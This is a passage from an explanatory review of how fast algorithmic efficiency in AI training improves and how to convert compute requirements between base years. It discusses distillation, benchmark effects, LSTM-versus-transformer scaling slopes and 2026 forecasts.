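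Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, is more useful for converting between base years because the two models are about five years apart. They used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match that score. The result is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOM over the five years.

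The result could be too low or too high. The earlier GPT models' methods also improved from one release to the next, so the relationship overstates the effect of compute and understates algorithmic progress. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model's outputs, and developers had been trying to raise MMLU scores for years, so the result could also overstate progress. Even so, this is one of the few comparisons that cover almost exactly the period in question, and it supports the estimates in the lower half of the table.

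### Catching up with a model that already exists

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on a counterfactual, such as how much compute a developer in 2020 would have needed to match a leading 2025 model.

Hernandez and Brown thought catch-up rates understate progress toward a capability that nobody has reached. Catch-up rates can also overstate it, because a model that already has the capability makes later models easier to develop.

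Distillation is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 33-fold reduction equals more than three years of progress at 3 times a year. The 3% covers only DistilBERT's final training run, not the compute that went into BERT. Ho points out that if the largest existing model took 1e25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce it with less compute but cannot produce a more capable model with the same 1e25.

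Synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model, works in a similar way. A strong model can write large amounts of text aimed at the skills a weaker one lacks. Scher sees no good reason to exclude such gains, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. That is a fair argument about catch-up. It also partly applies at the frontier, since a leading model can write or filter data for its successor, but the developer of the first transformative model will have no transformative model to copy.

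The size of this bias is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues got about 6 times a year without distilled models and about 5 with them, so distillation does not seem to inflate their estimate. But developers rarely disclose whether they distilled a model, so the "undistilled" group may include distilled models. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the measured progress. Some gains from data don't depend on a stronger model. Developers spend billions of dollars on human experts, better filtering and practice environments for reinforcement learning. These methods would also help a developer train a more capable model than any that exists, but how much they would help depends on whether suitable data exist for the new capability.

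Newer models may also score higher because developers trained them with the benchmark in mind, or because test questions have leaked into the training data. Scher's index adds to this problem by including tests of tool use, which few developers were training for two years earlier. An older model looks weaker on such an index than on the tests of its own time, so matching its score later looks easier. Ho thinks training to the benchmark should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise somewhat beyond the tests.

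Differences between laboratories can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold saving were a month's progress, the annual rate would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million times. Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up to Grok or Llama and for catching up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

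Whitfill's objection about selection concerns the same differences. He made it about the 2024 study of perplexity, before the *Rosetta Stone* paper came out, and it applies only in part to the later work. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate k within model families that share one recipe, which avoids the distortion that arises when better laboratories choose different amounts of compute. They still compare b across laboratories, so their result depends on which developers are at the frontier each year. The objection applies fully to their regression and to their estimate of k from all models.

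His rough ninefold correction divides the growth rate, not the yearly multiple, so it would turn 3 times a year into 1.13.

### What the gains consist of

Byrnes checks whether the changes developers have made since 2018 add up to the claimed rates. He wrote quickly and said he was not an expert on the subject. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of 2 or 3 from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5 from five other common changes, and perhaps 2 from newer techniques.

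At 30% a year, the 2020-to-2025 factor is only 0.57 OOM, which falls between Cotra's values for her slower and faster hypotheses. On Byrnes's account, then, her rates were about right for core algorithms. He attributes the much higher measurements to other sources, including better data and distillation, techniques that let models read longer texts, and changes that efficiency figures do not capture well, such as training models to reason. He treats engineering work that keeps chips busy separately, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity.

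Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. Seven years at that rate would give a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects that the figure includes some gains already counted as growth in compute. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. Someone could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the growth in compute already includes it. But Amodei described 4 times a year as the current rate, so he may have believed that earlier progress was slower.

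Commenters persuaded Byrnes to revise some of his numbers. After one listed fifteen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that his main source had not tested, he raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x. The same commenter showed that large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and 38% to 55% in 2024, which supports leaving engineering work out of a long-run trend.

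The commenter also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that used about a tenth of the compute of the 2023 models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia to match them on a benchmark. None of the three used distillation. Byrnes replied that Gopher's data may explain the gap, since DeepMind trained it on about 20 times more text from books. The gap between laboratories was as large as the progress that the *Rosetta Stone* paper's main estimate attributes to more than a year, but the older model was the more efficient one.

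Another commenter objected to leaving reasoning out of the efficiency figures. Reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, which is a compute saving by the usual definition. A 2025 developer would certainly use those techniques, so Byrnes's 30% a year is too low as a full conversion rate, even if he is right about core algorithms.

### Rates in use during 2026

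Forecasts and policy papers published in 2026 use different rates of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of 6 times a year but uses 3 in its own calculation. It multiplies the 3 by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for investment, so effective compute grows 11.25 times a year, which it rounds down to 10. Using 6 instead of 3 would give 22.5 before rounding.

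*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year when discussing rules that apply above a threshold of training compute. It considers how soon more developers could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. Once one developer has built such a model, catch-up progress is the right measure, and it should include gains from distillation if others can access the model's outputs.

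*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how much this disagreement matters for a different forecast, whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more compute or more human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The model concerns the compute used to run AI systems, so forecasters cannot use its rate to convert a training requirement.

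## 2025–2026: Whether one conversion factor holds at every compute scale

Published rates of algorithmic progress range from about 2 to 60 times a year. Whichever rate they use, forecasters divide every compute requirement by one number. That is correct only if new methods save the same proportion of compute in large training runs as in small ones. Experiments from November 2025 suggest that the largest improvement of the past decade saved far more compute in large runs. They also raise the possibility that growth in compute drives measured progress more than time does.

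### Capability lines with different slopes

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, and that the old and new methods each have their own line:

old methods: capability = a0 + b0 × log10 C

new methods: capability = a1 + b1 × log10 C

A forecaster has a requirement C_old, which assumes the old methods, and wants the compute C_new that gives the same capability with the new ones. Setting the two capabilities equal and solving gives the conversion factor K = C_old / C_new in orders of magnitude:

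log10 K = (a1 − a0) / b1 + (1 − b0 / b1) × log10 C_old

If the lines are parallel, b0 equals b1, the last term is zero and K is the same at every scale. The usual formula covers only this case. As the requirement grows, K rises if the new line is steeper and falls if it is flatter.

A forecaster may instead start from a model trained with the new methods and ask how much compute the old ones would have needed. The same algebra then gives:

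log10 K = (a1 − a0) / b0 + (b1 / b0 − 1) × log10 C_new

The slopes in these two formulas differ. If the new line is 1.39 times as steep as the old one, K grows by 0.28 OOM for each OOM of the old method's compute and by 0.39 OOM for each OOM of the new method's. A graph of efficiency gains against compute is therefore ambiguous unless the axis label specifies which method's compute is plotted.

### Transformers against LSTMs

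In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network commonly used for language modelling before the transformer. They trained both on web text at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the runs used between 1e13 and 1e18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs below 1e17. GPT-3 used about 1e23 FLOP, five OOM more than the largest of these runs.

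They scored each model by its loss on unseen text and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute removes. They then fitted a power law to the remainder. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so its exponent serves as b in the formulas above. In the revised version of the paper, the exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of 1.39.

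In the November 2025 version, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer trained with 1e15 FLOP, and 26 times as much as one trained with 3e16 FLOP. The LSTM would need about 8e17 FLOP to match the larger transformer, but Epoch AI says the LSTM runs stopped at 1e17 FLOP. The 26-fold gain therefore seems to depend on extending the LSTM's fitted line past its data.

These two points nearly determine the estimated gain at much larger scales. The gain rises from 0.80 to 1.41 OOM while the transformer's compute rises by 1.48 OOM, a log-log slope of 0.42. Extending that line by another 6.5 OOM, to 1e23 FLOP, adds 2.7 OOM and gives a gain of about 14,000 times. The published extrapolation is 21,400 times, or 10,700 without the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. Over this distance, changing the slope by 0.05 would change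 the result by a factor of two.

Epoch AI translates this gain into 2.23 times a year. In the paper, Gundlach and colleagues give that rate for a smaller gain of 6,930 times, which they calculated for 2012 to 2023 at 1.3e22 FLOP. The rate corresponds to a halving time of about ten months, slightly longer than the eight months Ho and colleagues estimated for the same years.

The revised version lowers the total gain for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, although the gains at the two measured loss levels rose slightly, to 7.9 and 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, equivalent to halving times of about 15 and 9 months. The range is much narrower as a yearly rate than as a total.

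### Improvements that save the same at every scale

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later changes to the original design, in the activation function, normalisation, word-position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its scaling line was almost parallel to the modern transformer's. Together, the four changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, and the reduction was no larger at higher compute.

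The same changes looked more valuable when tested one at a time in a model of 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step raised training efficiency by 87%, rotary position encoding by 44% and the newer activation function by 17%, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted saving of 3.55 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern design than in its original one, so swapping it in exaggerates how much its replacement helped. For the same reason, a forecaster who multiplies the gains from individual innovations to get a conversion factor will probably overstate it.

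The other change whose value grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. A 2020 OpenAI paper led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to put more of any extra compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting waste by assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule and that Chinchilla's is correct; they did not train models to test this. The waste is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP and, in the November version, nearly 10 at the compute they projected for 2025.

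The move from LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352 to the revised total of 3,360, and the Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of 3.7. Together they multiply to about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts, contributes a factor of 2.6.

### What is left between 2020 and 2025

A conversion from 2020 to 2025 should exclude most of this progress, because developers already had the transformer in 2020. That leaves the Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts and part of the 1.33 from Gundlach and colleagues' accounting. The table multiplies the two larger factors. Its other mixture-of-experts values come from two studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 1e22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 times at 1e20 FLOP, and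 in both the gain grows with compute.

| Chinchilla gain | Mixture-of-experts gain | 2020 to 2025 | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (top of Ho and colleagues' later range) | 2× | 0.51 OOM (3.2×) | 36 months |
| 3.7× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2× | 0.87 OOM (7.4×) | 21 months |
| 3.7× | 7× | 1.41 OOM (26×) | 13 months |
| 3.7× | 20× | 1.87 OOM (74×) | 10 months |

The lower rows may be too high, since gains measured separately tend to shrink when developers combine them. All four rows are still below the 2.26 OOM that an eight-month halving time gives, and the top row is Cotra's three-year rate. The table is a partial conversion because it leaves out better data and post-training, and the rest of any faster conversion has to come from those two sources.

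### Converting a requirement near 1e35

If the eight-month halving time is right for a 2025 model trained with 1e25 FLOP, its conversion factor is 181, and developers using 2020 methods would have needed 1.8e27 FLOP to match it. A requirement of 1e35 in 2020 FLOP is 7.7 OOM higher, and the conversion factor there depends on how the line's slope changed between 2020 and 2025.

| Slope of the 2025 line relative to 2020 | Conversion at 1e35 | 1e35 in 2025 FLOP |
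|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.85 OOM | 1.4e33 |
| 1.00 (parallel) | 2.26 OOM | 5.5e32 |
| 1.05 | 2.63 OOM | 2.4e32 |
| 1.10 | 2.96 OOM | 1.1e32 |
| 1.39 (as from LSTM to transformer) | 4.42 OOM | 3.8e30 |

A 10% change in slope lowers the compute requirement fivefold, which brings the forecast date forward by about eight months if effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. A change in slope as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer would bring the date forward by about two years. Nobody has measured the slope of 2020 methods against that of 2025 methods at these scales.

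The near-parallel lines of the retro and modern transformers favour a ratio close to 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, also supports this. It compared model sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for family and benchmark, and 95% after also adjusting for how far each model was from the most efficient balance of parameters and training data. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute and levels off slightly at the highest compute. But both families are transformers from 2024, so their agreement cannot show whether the line became steeper after 2020.

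The Chinchilla correction favours a ratio above 1, but its size depends on how the base year is defined. The waste from Kaplan's rule grows with scale, and a straight-line extrapolation would put it above three OOM for a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, making the conversion enormous. This assumes that a developer with 2020 algorithms and 1e35 FLOP would have followed Kaplan's rule without checking it. Under Davidson's reading of "2020 algorithms", researchers would have two to five years to experiment at the new scale, and would very likely have found the mistake, as DeepMind did in 2022. The requirement in 2020 FLOP would then already include the Chinchilla gain, so a forecaster should leave it out of the conversion.

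### Progress that comes from growth in compute

Scale-dependent methods can produce a steady yearly rate without any new inventions. Suppose that developers stop improving their methods but keep training larger transformers. Each larger model saves more compute relative to an LSTM, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline will record progress. If i is the rate of genuinely new savings and g is the growth of compute, both in OOM a year, the measured rate is:

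measured rate = i + (b1 / b0 − 1) × g

Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute for notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. With a slope ratio of 1.39, the second term adds 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.7. In their November calculation for transformers with mixture-of-experts, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. It is 63% a year relative to an LSTM, equivalent to a halving time of 17 months. Relative to a transformer without mixture-of-experts, the same models save a constant factor of 2, so the rate is zero.

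Forethought calculated from the November figures that, if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, the gain over an LSTM would fall from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time of efficiency would lengthen from about 7 months to 13. These doubling times assume that all of the gain came after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, when a developer could already have built their LSTM, which gives doubling times of about 11 and 21 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer itself, so efficiency at 1e18 FLOP would double far more slowly if counted from 2020.

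A rate measured this way falls when compute growth slows. At a slope ratio of 1.39, cutting compute growth from 4.1 to 1.6 times a year would reduce the second term from 0.24 to 0.08 OOM a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) forecasts that limits on investment or chip manufacturing will slow compute scaling around 2029, and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later. A forecaster who extends a rate from the 2010s past that point would be assuming that compute growth, one of the causes of that rate, had not slowed.

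A new method lowers the compute needed for a fixed capability once, when someone invents it, by the amount it saves at that scale. Later growth in compute does not lower the requirement again. A requirement of 1e35 FLOP therefore falls in steps, and the yearly rate from successively larger models does not give the size or timing of those steps. Restating an old requirement in 2025 FLOP means finding how much the methods that exist in 2025 save at 1e35. Any projection beyond 2025 requires guessing how many more methods researchers will find.

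Compute could still govern how quickly they find them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers spend on experiments:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

λ measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Halving compute growth therefore also halves time horizon growth in this model. If the model also includes human researchers, time horizon growth falls by about 45%. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker project that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued.

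The time-horizon model and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments both imply that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did, but they differ on whether one conversion factor holds at every compute scale. In the model, efficiency multiplies training compute by the same number at every scale, so the capability lines stay parallel and a single factor is valid. The model links progress to compute by assuming that experimental compute is the main limit on research, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute.

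Forethought argues that scale-dependence could move a forecast of future progress in either direction. Historical progress at constant compute looks slower than forecasters had thought, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But larger runs may make some methods worthwhile for the first time, and their value cannot be inferred from experience at smaller scales. Compute growth would also make such methods easier to notice. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 1e15 FLOP. A well-tuned older design might have hidden that gain, whereas a gain of 100 times or more would be obvious.

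### Small runs, missing data and post-training

The headline gain depends on a longer extrapolation than is usually described. The largest transformer runs used about 1e18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below 1e23. But an LSTM would need around 1e27 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1e23, and the LSTM runs stopped below 1e17, so the gain extends the LSTM's line by about ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that the slopes themselves might change with scale, and notes that the project had little compute. Gundlach and colleagues do cite an independent estimate near their own for a more moderate extrapolation. They find a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, compared with the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer.

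The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally for each design, but they accept that a better training recipe could narrow the gap or change the slope. Earlier work on speech recognition also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, so poor tuning is less likely to be the only cause of the difference in slope.

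Data is the larger omission in a conversion from 2020 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text because losses on different datasets cannot be compared. They found published estimates of gains of up to 3 times from better data, but considered them too uncertain to include in their totals. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small-scale experiment on a similar period, starting in 2019. It compares the effect of changing the model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with the effect of changing the data from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Data contributed most of the gain. The article warns against concluding that work on models mattered much less, and a small-scale experiment would understate a method whose value grows with compute.

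Better data may change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the choice of data sets the scaling exponent, and Forethought cites a paper in which data filtering helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones. If that result holds, the gain from filtering would shrink at larger compute requirements, whereas the transformer's gain grows.

Nobody has published a curve of efficiency gain against compute for post-training. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends strongly on scale, because training can only reinforce successes if the model sometimes succeeds. That would make the conversion larger for a requirement of 1e35 than for a model of 1e25, by an unknown amount. Epoch AI also observes in its essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.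 Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain that improvement, and Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause.
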